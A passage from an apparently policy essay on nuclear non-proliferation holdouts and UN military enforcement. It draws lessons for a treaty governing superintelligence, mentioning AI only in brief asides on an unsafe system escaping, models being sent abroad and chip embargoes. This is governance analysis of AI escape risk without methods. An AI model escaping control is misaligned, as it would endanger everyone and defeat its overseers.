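In 1968 Gandhi assured parliament that India did not propose to make nuclear weapons, as a minister later recalled in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1995). On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and described the test as peaceful. Husain had already told Gandhi that the distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable". The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

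After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales. In 1978 the United States stopped exporting reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, but the rest of the group did not adopt that condition until 1992. The ban hurt India, which has little good uranium, and by 2008 a fuel shortage was forcing many of its power reactors to run well below capacity. But the ban never came close to ending the weapons programme, which needed far less uranium than the power stations.

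### Pakistan's answer to India

Pakistan voted for the treaty at the UN in 1968 but would not join without India. It began its weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after losing a war with India and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. In 2007 a government spokeswoman was still giving the original reason. Pakistan had no obligation to join, she said, because India had refused, according to JURIST's *Pakistan reaffirms rejection of nuclear weapons treaty after latest missile test* (2007). Eight years later the foreign secretary called the treaty discriminatory and asked, "Why should we?" (Dawn's *Pakistan will not sign NPT says foreign secretary* reports the exchange.)

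The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan gave Pakistan's programme its fastest route to a bomb. He had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European uranium company, and came home in 1975 with designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium.

The United States then alternated between aiding and sanctioning Pakistan for more than twenty years. President Carter cut off aid in 1979 because of the enrichment work. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance, so in 1981 Congress waived the ban and approved a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion. A 1985 law allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. In 1990 George H. W. Bush declined to certify, and the aid stopped. The United States imposed further sanctions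 after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998. George W. Bush lifted them in September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington.

Khan was by then selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all of which were members of the treaty when they began dealing with him. In February 2004 he confessed on television, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day. The government said it had not authorised the sales and did not let American investigators question him. Four months later, the United States named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. The Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which covered smugglers everywhere and did not name Pakistan.

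The Khan network is perhaps the most worrying part of this history for a steward's founders. Pakistan had promised nothing under the treaty, and a few people working from its territory helped three members cheat. Centrifuges have to be shipped, so customs officers can seize them, as they did on a ship bound for Libya in 2003, but a holdout's engineers could send a trained AI abroad over the internet.

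Pakistan has about 170 nuclear weapons, according to *Pakistan*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In 2025 it signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, describes this as the first case of a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty extending its deterrent to another country, but Pakistani ministers have given conflicting accounts of whether the pact covers nuclear weapons.

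### The tests of 1998 and Resolution 1172

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. On 6 June the Security Council condemned both countries in a unanimous resolution, printed with the debate in the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998). The Council demanded an end to testing, and called on both to stop developing nuclear weapons and producing material for them. It urged them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty "without delay and without conditions", and recalled that neither could count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Canada's delegate said this mattered because other countries would want the same status if the official number of nuclear states could rise to seven.

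The resolution contained no sanctions. Sergey Lavrov, for Russia, welcomed this because he thought the sanctions individual countries had imposed were unjustified. Pakistan's delegate called the resolution "devoid of realism as well as legality and morality" and an attempt by the five official nuclear powers to legitimise their own arsenals. He said India's tests had left Pakistan no choice. The delegate of the United Arab Emirates complained that the Council applied a double standard by making an exception for Israel.

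Neither country has tested again. The *Statement by the Spokesperson* from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms that Pakistan's last tests were in May 1998. The resolution was only partly responsible, because India had announced a moratorium before the Council voted. Both governments ignored the rest of the resolution. In 2000 an Indian minister told parliament that India was a nuclear-weapon state and "cannot join the NPT as a non-nuclear weapon state" (Panja, in *Regarding Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference*). He added that India was already following the treaty's rules for nuclear members, such as not helping others to get nuclear weapons.

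Individual countries' sanctions did not last either. American law required the government to cut off most aid and credit to India and Pakistan, but within weeks Congress exempted farm exports because American growers wanted to sell wheat to Pakistan. By the end of September 2001, the United States had waived the rest.

### What India gave for the 2008 waiver

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to open civil nuclear trade between their countries without India joining the treaty. Bush wanted a strong partner in Asia as China grew more powerful. Congress changed American law the following year, but India also needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 members decided by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, but they gave way after heavy American pressure, and the group granted the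 exemption on 6 September 2008.

India agreed to separate its civil nuclear sites from its military ones and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent inspection by 2014. It accepted additional inspection rules at civil sites, continued its moratorium on testing and promised to support a treaty ending the production of bomb material. It also brought its export controls into line with those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.

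India kept eight power reactors and all its military plants closed to inspectors, and faced no limit on how many bombs it could build. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had about 180 warheads at the start of 2025.

Inspectors now see much more of India's nuclear industry than they did before the waiver, as its supporters point out. Critics answer that imported fuel for the power stations leaves more of India's own uranium for weapons. They also think the waiver showed other governments that a country could refuse to join, build the bomb and still receive the benefits of membership. Pakistan asked for similar terms and did not get them. One of its ambassadors later said that the suppliers had missed a chance to make India accept the test-ban treaty in return (Dawn's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to N-test moratorium*), and Pakistan was still objecting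 to such exemptions at the UN in APP's *Non-proliferation regime undermined by discriminatory waivers amid growing nuclear dangers*.

Offering a powerful holdout a deal like India's, with inspectors in its commercial data centres but not its military ones, would make sense only if outsiders could be confident that the closed sites were too small to build a superintelligence. India's deal worked tolerably well for reactors because India already had the bomb and a few more warheads changed little. With superintelligence, a single closed site could be enough to build what the treaty was meant to prevent.

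### Israel's undeclared weapons

Israel also voted for the treaty in 1968. According to an American memo from the spring of 1969, quoted by Israel National News, Israel's official position was that it was still studying the implications of signing. Later Israeli governments argued that membership had not stopped states such as Iraq from seeking the bomb, and that a secure peace in the region must come before disarmament. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and its stated policy is that it will not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East.

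Israel's underlying motive was fear. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in July 1969 that the Israelis were more likely than almost anyone to use the bomb because they were one of the few peoples "whose survival is genuinely threatened" (History News Network, *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*).

Israel already had a nuclear device by 1967, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a collection of declassified American documents. Most of Nixon's senior officials considered the programme a threat and wanted to act. They could put pressure on Israel by holding back the American Phantom jets it was waiting for. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that failing to use this pressure would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel", the National Security Archive reports. Nixon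 refused to hold back the jets. Burr and Cohen (2014) write in *Electronic Briefing Book No. 485* that he "overrode" the near consensus of his advisers. He had already told his government in February 1969, when he decided to ratify the treaty, not to plan any pressure on other countries to join.

Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, suggested that the United States could not control the programme and might not want to try, and that the most it might achieve was to persuade the Israelis "to keep what they have secret". He reasoned that the international consequences would begin only when the weapons became public. He acknowledged that this policy would be hard to defend if anyone found out.

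Nixon met Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, on 26 September 1969. No written record of the meeting is available, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test or declare a weapon and that he agreed to stop pressing her. In February 1970 the Israeli ambassador told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House then ended the yearly American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona. In 1975 the State Department still would not tell Congress it was sure that Israel had the bomb, though American intelligence was convinced. The Stockholm institute estimates that Israel had about 90 warheads in 2025.

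By not admitting that it had nuclear weapons, Israel reduced the pressure on Arab governments to respond to them. But secrecy would not make an unsafe superintelligence any less dangerous if it escaped, and outsiders would have less warning.

### Whether outsiders did better than members

Israel, which never joined the treaty, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and later nuclear sites in Iran while Iraq and Iran were both members. No coalition has tried to disarm India, Pakistan or Israel by force.

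North Korea is a useful comparison because it joined the treaty and then left. It joined in 1985 and secretly made plutonium while a member. In 1993 it gave the three months' notice that Article X requires, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The other members have never formally decided whether this was valid. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions that grew much heavier over the next decade. It now has perhaps 50 warheads.

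The complaint that states outside the treaty were treated more gently than members is partly true but easy to exaggerate. It holds mainly when comparing states that tried to build a bomb. Most members did not try, so they have never faced sanctions or bombing. India, which never joined, was largely shut out of the nuclear market for 34 years.

One explanation is that the holdouts had powerful friends. Pakistan is the best evidence for this, because its legal position stayed the same from 1979 to 2001 while American treatment of it changed four times, mostly in response to events in Afghanistan. But a powerful friend can also put pressure on a state. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. The United States threatened to reconsider its military protection of South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1975 and gave up the plant the next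 year. Nixon could have put similar pressure on Israel by threatening to withhold jets, but he decided not to.

The ability to retaliate seems to have protected states from attack much more reliably than staying outside the treaty did. Israel already had a nuclear device when the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan did not, and for some years they could have been attacked without risk of a nuclear reply, until they built their own bombs. Iraq and Iran had no bomb when they were attacked. North Korea could devastate Seoul with conventional artillery even before it had nuclear weapons.

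The holdouts had also broken no promise under the treaty, which mattered most for sanctions. If a member breaches its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council, giving other governments an official finding to act on. The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran but only condemned India and Pakistan. Broken promises do not explain every case, though. Israel bombed Iraq in 1981 when nobody had found Iraq in breach, and Canada believed that India had broken a promise in 1974.

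This pattern would be dangerous in a founding treaty. A government that secretly hoped to build its own superintelligence would be better off not signing, because it would avoid inspections and could not be accused of breaking the treaty. The founders could reduce that advantage by tying chip sales to inspection instead of membership, as the Secure Chips Agreement would, but they would have to apply the rule to friendly governments too.

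### The treaty in late 2026

Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026, diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks in New York but failed to agree on an eight-page statement. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected sites.

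The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked a plan, aimed largely at Israel, for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying. The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks such conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. That would probably produce more agreed documents, but it would not remove the grievance of Arab governments and Iran, which have watched Israel keep the bomb for half a century by staying out of the treaty.

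A withdrawal would be much more serious than a failed conference, because the treaty's rules remain in force even if a conference ends without an agreed statement. Iranian politicians have been discussing withdrawal since the war. On 20 September 2026 lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By October the IAEA had reported Iran to the Security Council. In November a senior member of parliament questioned the treaty's use after the attacks and called leaving it a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)).

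On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that several bills to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty were ready and that parliament would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) also reports that Mohsen Rezai, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had said Iran might leave if the fighting resumed. The bills may therefore be partly meant to deter another attack.

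If Iran did leave, it would have a stronger legal case than North Korea had. Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It would be hard to argue that two rounds of bombing aimed at Iran's nuclear programme do not qualify. Three months after giving notice, Iran would no longer be a party to the treaty, though it would still be responsible for any violations it committed as a member.

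### Nine nuclear states

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, since bombs are expensive and American protection made them unnecessary for many allies. But its inspections let rivals check on each other, and a government that had joined needed a reason to leave, which strengthened officials who opposed a bomb.

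Several holdouts later joined the treaty. Argentina and Brazil had stayed out and enriched uranium outside international inspection. In the 1998 debate on Resolution 1172, Argentina's delegate described how the two countries' presidents had visited each other's enrichment plants, which helped end their rivalry. Argentina had joined the treaty by then, and Brazil joined three months later.

South Africa went further and dismantled six bombs that its white minority government had built in secret. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling, brought the country into the treaty in July 1991 and revealed the programme two years later. Sanctions had made South Africa poorer and more isolated, but de Klerk acted when the reasons for the bomb were disappearing. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was in decline, and apartheid was ending. Some historians add that his government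 did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successor.

South Africa is the only country that has given up nuclear weapons it built itself in order to join the treaty. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined in the 1990s and sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia, but Russia's invasions of Ukraine have since made that decision look like a mistake. India, Pakistan and Israel still face the enemies that made them want nuclear weapons, and none has moved closer to giving them up and joining.

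The hopeful reading of this record is the better one for nuclear weapons. Each additional nuclear state makes a catastrophe more likely, so nine are far better than 25, and the world has lived with three armed holdouts through deterrence and luck. But an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone the first time a state built one. By that standard, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed three times with the holdouts and a fourth time with North Korea, even though nearly every country joined it.

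The pessimistic reading therefore fits superintelligence better, although delaying a holdout would still be valuable if a working governing superintelligence could contain a rival system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members were fairly good at delaying nuclear programs. Persuading a determined holdout to stop would be much harder. South Africa gave up its bombs when the dangers that had led it to build them went away, but a state that built a superintelligence because it feared the governing one would still face that danger.

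## Collective military enforcement from Korea in 1950 to the Gulf War in 1991

The Security Council has twice backed a major war, first in Korea in 1950 and then against Iraq in 1991. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, it only condemned them. Founders who want to force a holdout to comply will probably cite the two wars as proof that collective security, in which states act jointly against a state that breaks the peace, can work.

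### The forces that members never supplied

The UN's founders had watched the League of Nations fail to stop Japan, Italy and Germany in the 1930s, and they wanted the new organisation to have troops. *Chapter VII* of the UN Charter sets out the steps for enforcement. Under Article 39, the Security Council first decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 lets it cut off a state's trade, transport and diplomatic relations. If that would not be enough, Article 42 lets it act "by air, sea, or land forces".

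Article 43 of the UN Charter was supposed to provide the Security Council with forces. Every member promised to make an agreement with the Council listing the troops, bases and rights of passage it would supply on request. Members would also keep air units ready for immediate use. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, would direct the forces under the Council.

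No country ever signed such an agreement. *Article 43*, the United Nations' record of how it has applied the clause, describes the only serious attempt to negotiate one. In April 1947 the Military Staff Committee sent the Security Council general principles. The five permanent members agreed that they should supply most of the troops at first, but disagreed about each one's share. The Soviet Union wanted all five to give forces of equal size and similar composition. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one country could send mainly ships and another mainly infantry. The Soviet Union had a huge army but a weak navy and few long-range bombers, and it probably expected the Americans to dominate a force built from comparable contributions.

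They also disagreed about when troops should go home. The Soviet Union wanted them home within thirty to ninety days after a war, while the others would have let the Council set the date. China and France wanted a right to take their units back in a national emergency, but the other three did not accept this. The Council stopped discussing the principles in July 1947. A British minister later blamed the deadlock on "the Soviet attitude", according to Hansard's *HL Deb 21 February 1962 vol 237 c803WA* (1962). But Britain had taken one side in the argument, and American negotiators had been inflexible too.

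Even with an agreement, the great powers would have been safe from the force. Under the draft principles, only the Council could decide to use it, so any permanent member could have vetoed its use. The UN's planners accepted this in 1945 because they thought a war against a great power would be another world war.

### Korea and the empty Soviet chair

Without troops of its own, the Council had to ask willing states to fight for it. It first did this in Korea, which Japan had ruled until 1945. Soviet troops then occupied the country north of the 38th parallel, and American troops occupied the south. White's legal history *The Korean War* describes how the UN arranged elections for the whole country in 1948, but the Soviet Union kept UN observers out of the north. Two governments emerged, each claiming all of Korea, and neither belonged to the UN. Potter's *Legal Aspects of the Situation in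 Korea* (1950) points out that no UN member outside the Soviet bloc recognised the northern government.

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 25 June 1950* (1950), known as Resolution 82, called the attack a breach of the peace and told the North to withdraw. Nine members voted for it and Yugoslavia abstained. Two days later, Resolution 83 recommended that UN members give South Korea whatever help it needed to repel the attack and restore peace in the area. It passed with seven votes, the minimum required in the Council, which then had eleven members. Yugoslavia voted against, and Egypt and India did not take part.

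The Soviet Union could have vetoed both resolutions, but its delegate had been boycotting the Council since January because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat. In an August letter to Czechoslovakia's president, Klement Gottwald, Stalin (1950) wrote that the Soviet Union had returned to stop the Americans from using "the flag of the Security Council as a smokescreen". He also claimed that its absence had left the United States free to entangle itself in Korea. The historian Donggil Kim's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* interprets the letter as implying that Stalin hoped to use a Chinese intervention to shift the global balance of power. But Stalin was writing after the event and may have been describing a mistake as a deliberate plan.

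Korea is a poor precedent because the Security Council acted while the Soviet Union was boycotting it and so did not cast a veto. The Soviet Union may have missed the vote by mistake, which no permanent member has done since, or it may have stayed away deliberately, in which case the Council acted only because a government that could have blocked it was willing to let it act.

The Soviet Union argued that the Security Council's 1950 resolutions on Korea were illegal because neither it nor the Communist government in Beijing had voted for them. The UN's lawyers replied that absence counts as abstention, and White reports that most commentators agree. A smaller group of lawyers objects that the Council had no real control over the war it had approved.

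The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 7 July 1950* (1950), known as Resolution 84, recommended that contributing countries put their forces under "a unified command under the United States". It let the commander fly the UN flag and asked the United States for reports. Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a committee of states to coordinate and supervise the help, but the American government did not want any body between itself and its commander. The United States sent the Council 59 reports during the war. White thinks the Council gave no meaningful direction after Resolution 84.

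Fifteen countries sent armed forces to Korea alongside the United States, and five more sent medical units, according to Danzik's *Coalition Forces in the Korean War* (1994). The Wilson Center's *The “Greater” UN Coalition during the Korean War* describes a newer count of 63 countries, which includes those that sent only money or supplies. Support was broad, but the United States and South Korea did most of the fighting. In December 1951 the United States supplied half of the ground forces, 86% of the naval forces and 93% of the air forces, and South Korea supplied most of the rest. The other countries together supplied about 10% of the ground forces and 1% of the air forces.

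### Crossing the 38th parallel

By August 1950 North Korea had pushed the defenders into a corner around the port of Pusan. On 15 September American-led forces landed behind the North Korean lines at Inchon, and within weeks the North Koreans were retreating across the 38th parallel. Having repelled the attack, the coalition had to decide whether to stop at the parallel.

The Soviet delegate was back in the Security Council and could veto a resolution there, so Britain took the matter to the General Assembly. On 7 October the Assembly voted 47 to 5, with 7 abstentions, to recommend elections for a single Korean government and "all appropriate steps" to ensure stability throughout Korea. TIME's *For a Free Korea* read the resolution as an implicit instruction to cross the 38th parallel. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, argued that the parallel was an imaginary line without political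 or military significance. White has little doubt that the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, would have gone north even without the vote.

China's foreign ministry warned on 10 October that the Chinese people could not "stand idly by". On 24 October President Truman told the Assembly that its members had crushed the aggressors and proved that the Charter worked. Chinese troops entered the war the next day. By late November they numbered 200,000, and they drove the coalition out of the North and captured Seoul. Truman openly considered using nuclear weapons.

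White finds that China went to war reluctantly. Its leaders wanted to help an ally and feared having an American army on their border, from which Japan had invaded Manchuria a generation earlier. They did not believe Truman's promise to stop at the Yalu River.

The UN could do little to stop China from fighting in Korea. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on China to withdraw. In February 1951 the General Assembly voted 44 to 7, with 9 abstentions, to find that China had engaged in aggression, and in May it voted 47 to none to recommend an arms embargo. The United Nations table of that session's resolutions records both votes. China already got its weapons from the Soviet Union, so the embargo made little difference on the battlefield.

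The front settled near the 38th parallel in 1951. Armistice talks began that July and took two years, largely because the two sides disagreed about whether to send home prisoners who did not want to go. They signed an armistice on 27 July 1953 but have still not signed a peace treaty.

Estimates of civilian deaths in the Korean War range from one to two million. *Aftermath of the war*, on the Australian government's Anzac Portal, gives a probable toll of about 700,000 in the South and 900,000 in the North. It also lists about 183,000 Chinese, 140,000 North Korean and 36,574 American military deaths. Its figure of 47,000 South Korean military deaths looks much too low, since the South Korean government counts about 138,000.

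Most of those deaths came after the coalition had pushed the invaders back. If it had stopped at the 38th parallel in October 1950, the war might have ended on roughly the same line nearly three years earlier. At the time, though, many governments reasonably feared that North Korea would rebuild its army and attack again.

### Uniting for Peace

The Korean War also produced an attempt to get around the veto. The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), which passed on 3 November by 52 votes to 5, allows the Assembly to recommend collective measures, including armed force, when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. Any seven members of the Council, or a majority of UN members, could call an emergency session within 24 hours. The Assembly also asked every country to keep some units trained and ready for UN service, a second attempt to obtain the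 forces that Article 43 had failed to supply, but hardly any country did so.

The Soviet delegate complained that the Americans had a majority under their "thumb" and wanted to be bound only by it. Canada's delegate asked what use unanimity was if states could achieve it only by doing nothing. Both had a point. The western majority of 1950 disappeared as dozens of former colonies joined the UN, and the United States lost its enthusiasm for letting the Assembly decide.

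Most later commentators accept that the Assembly may recommend force, but White describes the power as dormant. The Assembly has used the procedure for milder steps, such as sending the first UN peacekeeping force to Egypt in 1956, with Egypt's consent. In 2022, after Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, an emergency session condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5 but did not recommend the use of force against Russia.

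The resolution's wording would also limit a steward's founders. It mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. For a threat to the peace, the Assembly may recommend lesser measures. A holdout that trained a dangerous AI on its own territory would normally be a threat at most, so founders who relied on the resolution could ask for an embargo but not an attack. States would not have to join the embargo, since the Assembly can only recommend it.

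### Rhodesia and forty years of vetoes

Between the Korean War and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on only two governments, those of South Africa and Rhodesia. South Africa faced an arms embargo from 1977. Rhodesia is the better test because the sanctions against it eventually covered almost everything.

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony in which roughly one person in twenty was white. In November 1965 its white government declared independence to avoid majority rule. No country recognised the new state, and Britain asked the UN for help. In April 1966 the Council authorised Britain to use force to stop tankers from delivering oil for Rhodesia to Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique. That December the Council banned trade in oil, arms and several of Rhodesia's main exports, and in May 1968 it extended the ban to nearly all trade.

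The Royal Navy patrolled off Beira for nine years, while oil reached Rhodesia by other routes. South Africa and Portugal ignored the sanctions, and a British inquiry later found that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had helped to supply the country. In 1971 the US Congress allowed American companies to buy Rhodesian chrome again. Rhodesia's economy grew well until the mid-1970s. Its government gave way in 1979, fourteen years after sanctions began, following a guerrilla war, the end of Portuguese rule in Mozambique and pressure from South Africa. The sanctions added to the strain on the government but were not enough without the war.

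Chips could get past an embargo in the same ways, through a neighbouring state outside the treaty and through the parties' own companies. A chip embargo would have one advantage over the Rhodesian one, because very few countries can make advanced chips, whereas dozens could sell Rhodesia oil or buy its chrome.

The Council could act against Rhodesia because no permanent member was protecting it, though the permanent members still limited that action. In 1970 the United States cast its first veto, joining Britain to block a resolution that condemned Britain for not using force against the white government. The Council could do nothing when a permanent member was itself the invader. The Soviet Union vetoed resolutions on its invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Afghanistan in 1979. The United States blocked action against Israel many times, and in 1986 it vetoed a call to obey the International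 Court's judgment in favour of Nicaragua.

### How the Council voted for war with Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. It owed tens of billions of dollars from its war with Iran and had accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil. Within hours of the invasion, the Council passed Resolution 660, which called it a breach of the peace and demanded immediate withdrawal. Fourteen members voted for the resolution and Yemen did not take part. Four days later, Resolution 661 banned nearly all trade with Iraq by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining.

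These sanctions were much tighter than those on Rhodesia. In December the director of the CIA told Congress that the sanctions had cut off more than 90% of Iraq's imports and 97% of its exports, but he saw no sign that they would make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait soon. Some members of Congress wanted to give the sanctions another year, but the Bush administration feared that the coalition would fall apart before they worked.

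On 29 November the Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to enforce the earlier resolutions unless Iraq withdrew by 15 January. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

The end of the Cold War made this vote possible. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier, but Mikhail Gorbachev wanted good relations with the West and badly needed money. Saudi Arabia and its neighbours promised him billions of dollars in credit. China was trying to end its isolation after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and President Bush received its foreign minister at the White House the day after it abstained. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, spent much of November visiting Council members to win their votes. After Yemen's delegate voted no, an American official told him it was the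 most expensive vote he would ever cast. The United States then cut off most of its aid to Yemen, one of the poorest countries in the Arab world.

These deals weaken the claim that the Council judged the need for war impartially, though the resolution was still valid because governments may vote for any reason they like. Bargaining played a much smaller part in the condemnation of the invasion, because Iraq had tried to abolish a UN member and almost nobody defended that.

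The Security Council exercised even less control over the Gulf War than it had over the Korean War. The coalition fought without a UN flag or UN command, and in Resolution 678 the Council only asked states to keep it regularly informed. John Quigley, an American law professor whom White quotes, wrote that the Council "made not the slightest effort to exert any control". Some lawyers, including Eugene Rostow, think both wars were collective self-defence, which would not have needed the Council's permission. White thinks the Korean evidence favours UN enforcement, because the countries that fought there believed they were acting for the UN.

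About 35 countries joined the coalition against Iraq, and the United States supplied more than 500,000 of its roughly 700,000 troops. General Norman Schwarzkopf commanded the American and most other western forces, while a Saudi prince commanded the Arab forces. Bombing began on 17 January 1991. The ground offensive began on 24 February and lasted a hundred hours. The coalition lost a few hundred soldiers, many of them in accidents, while most estimates of Iraqi military deaths fall between 20,000 and 35,000. The US government estimated its extra costs at $61 billion, and its allies paid about $54 billion of that.

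President Bush stopped the war once Iraq had left Kuwait. Like Resolution 83 in 1950, Resolution 678 listed restoring peace "in the area" among its aims, and he could have read that as permission to march on Baghdad. But his Arab allies would not have supported that, and he did not want to occupy Iraq. This time no neighbour intervened and the coalition held together. However, Saddam Hussein remained in power, killed tens of thousands of people who rose against him that spring, and spent the next twelve years in conflict with the inspectors.

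### What inspectors found in a defeated country

Resolution 687, which the Council passed on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and all material that could be used in nuclear weapons. The IAEA would handle nuclear disarmament, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, would handle the rest. The trade embargo would stay until Iraq complied. Iraq accepted three days later, while protesting that the terms were unjust. It had little choice, but the Council could lawfully impose such terms on an aggressor.

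The inspectors had more power than any before them. They could go anywhere without notice, use their own aircraft and take away documents. Before the war, IAEA inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site without discovering the secret work in nearby buildings. In June 1991 a team tried to stop trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment, and Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. That September another team found records of the bomb programme, and Iraq held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to hand them back.

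By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and some 690 tonnes of chemical agents, and the IAEA had removed all of Iraq's weapons-usable uranium. Together they achieved far more than the bombing had. But a determined government can hide something small for years. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until July 1995, four years into the inspections, and admitted the full extent of the programme only after Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August. A trained AI would be easier to hide than a fermenter, though the data centre used to train it would not be.

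Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons in 1991 without keeping good records, so it could not prove to UNSCOM's inspectors that they were gone. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. In 2003 the two countries invaded Iraq, arguing that its breaches of Resolution 687 had revived the permission to use force in Resolution 678, which had been granted in 1990 to free Kuwait. Most international lawyers rejected this argument, and the invaders found no stockpiles of the banned weapons. To prevent such reuse, a steward's orders to use force should name a specific target and expire on a fixed date.

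### The two wars compared

| | Korea, 1950–53 | The Gulf, 1990–91 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | North Korea, which was not a UN member, invaded South Korea | Iraq, a UN member, invaded and annexed Kuwait, another member |
| Legal basis | Resolutions 82 and 83, which recommended help; later an Assembly resolution on unifying Korea | Resolutions 660, 661 and 678, which authorised "all necessary means" after a deadline |
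| Who commanded | An American general, under the UN flag | American and Saudi generals, without a UN flag |
| Who opposed | The Soviet Union, from outside the Council and then inside it; China, with its army | Cuba and Yemen, by voting; no great power fought for Iraq |
| Result | Stalemate near the original line after three years and probably well over two million deaths | Kuwait freed in six weeks; inspections and sanctions for twelve years |

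### Whether a holdout resembles North Korea or Iraq

Both wars were responses to an invasion. The treaty's founders may find it encouraging that being outside the UN did not protect North Korea, but the UN intervened because North Korea had invaded South Korea, which was also outside the UN. A state that only refuses to join the founding treaty has not invaded anyone, so its case differs from both wars.

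The Security Council has since become more willing to act without an invasion. White lists operations that it authorised in Somalia in 1992, Albania in 1997, East Timor in 1999, Haiti in 2004 and Libya in 2011, all in response to what it called threats to the peace. It could also call an uncontrolled superintelligence a threat to the peace, with better reason than in some of those cases. But the Council would have to find that the holdout's actions were dangerous, because staying out of a treaty would not be enough.

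Russia and China let the Libya resolution pass because its purpose was to protect civilians, but NATO then helped to overthrow the government. Both countries became much less willing to approve such operations. As in Korea, the aim had expanded once the fighting went well. A holdout could reasonably expect a steward that promised to disable one data centre to expand its aim in the same way.

Both large wars also depended on the United States. Many countries joined it, but none could have replaced it, and neither coalition would have fought without it. White concludes that the system responds more to a convergence of political, economic and military circumstances than to the seriousness of a threat. If the United States refused to join the founding treaty, its parties would lack the country that did most of the enforcing in both wars, and would have to consider enforcing against it.

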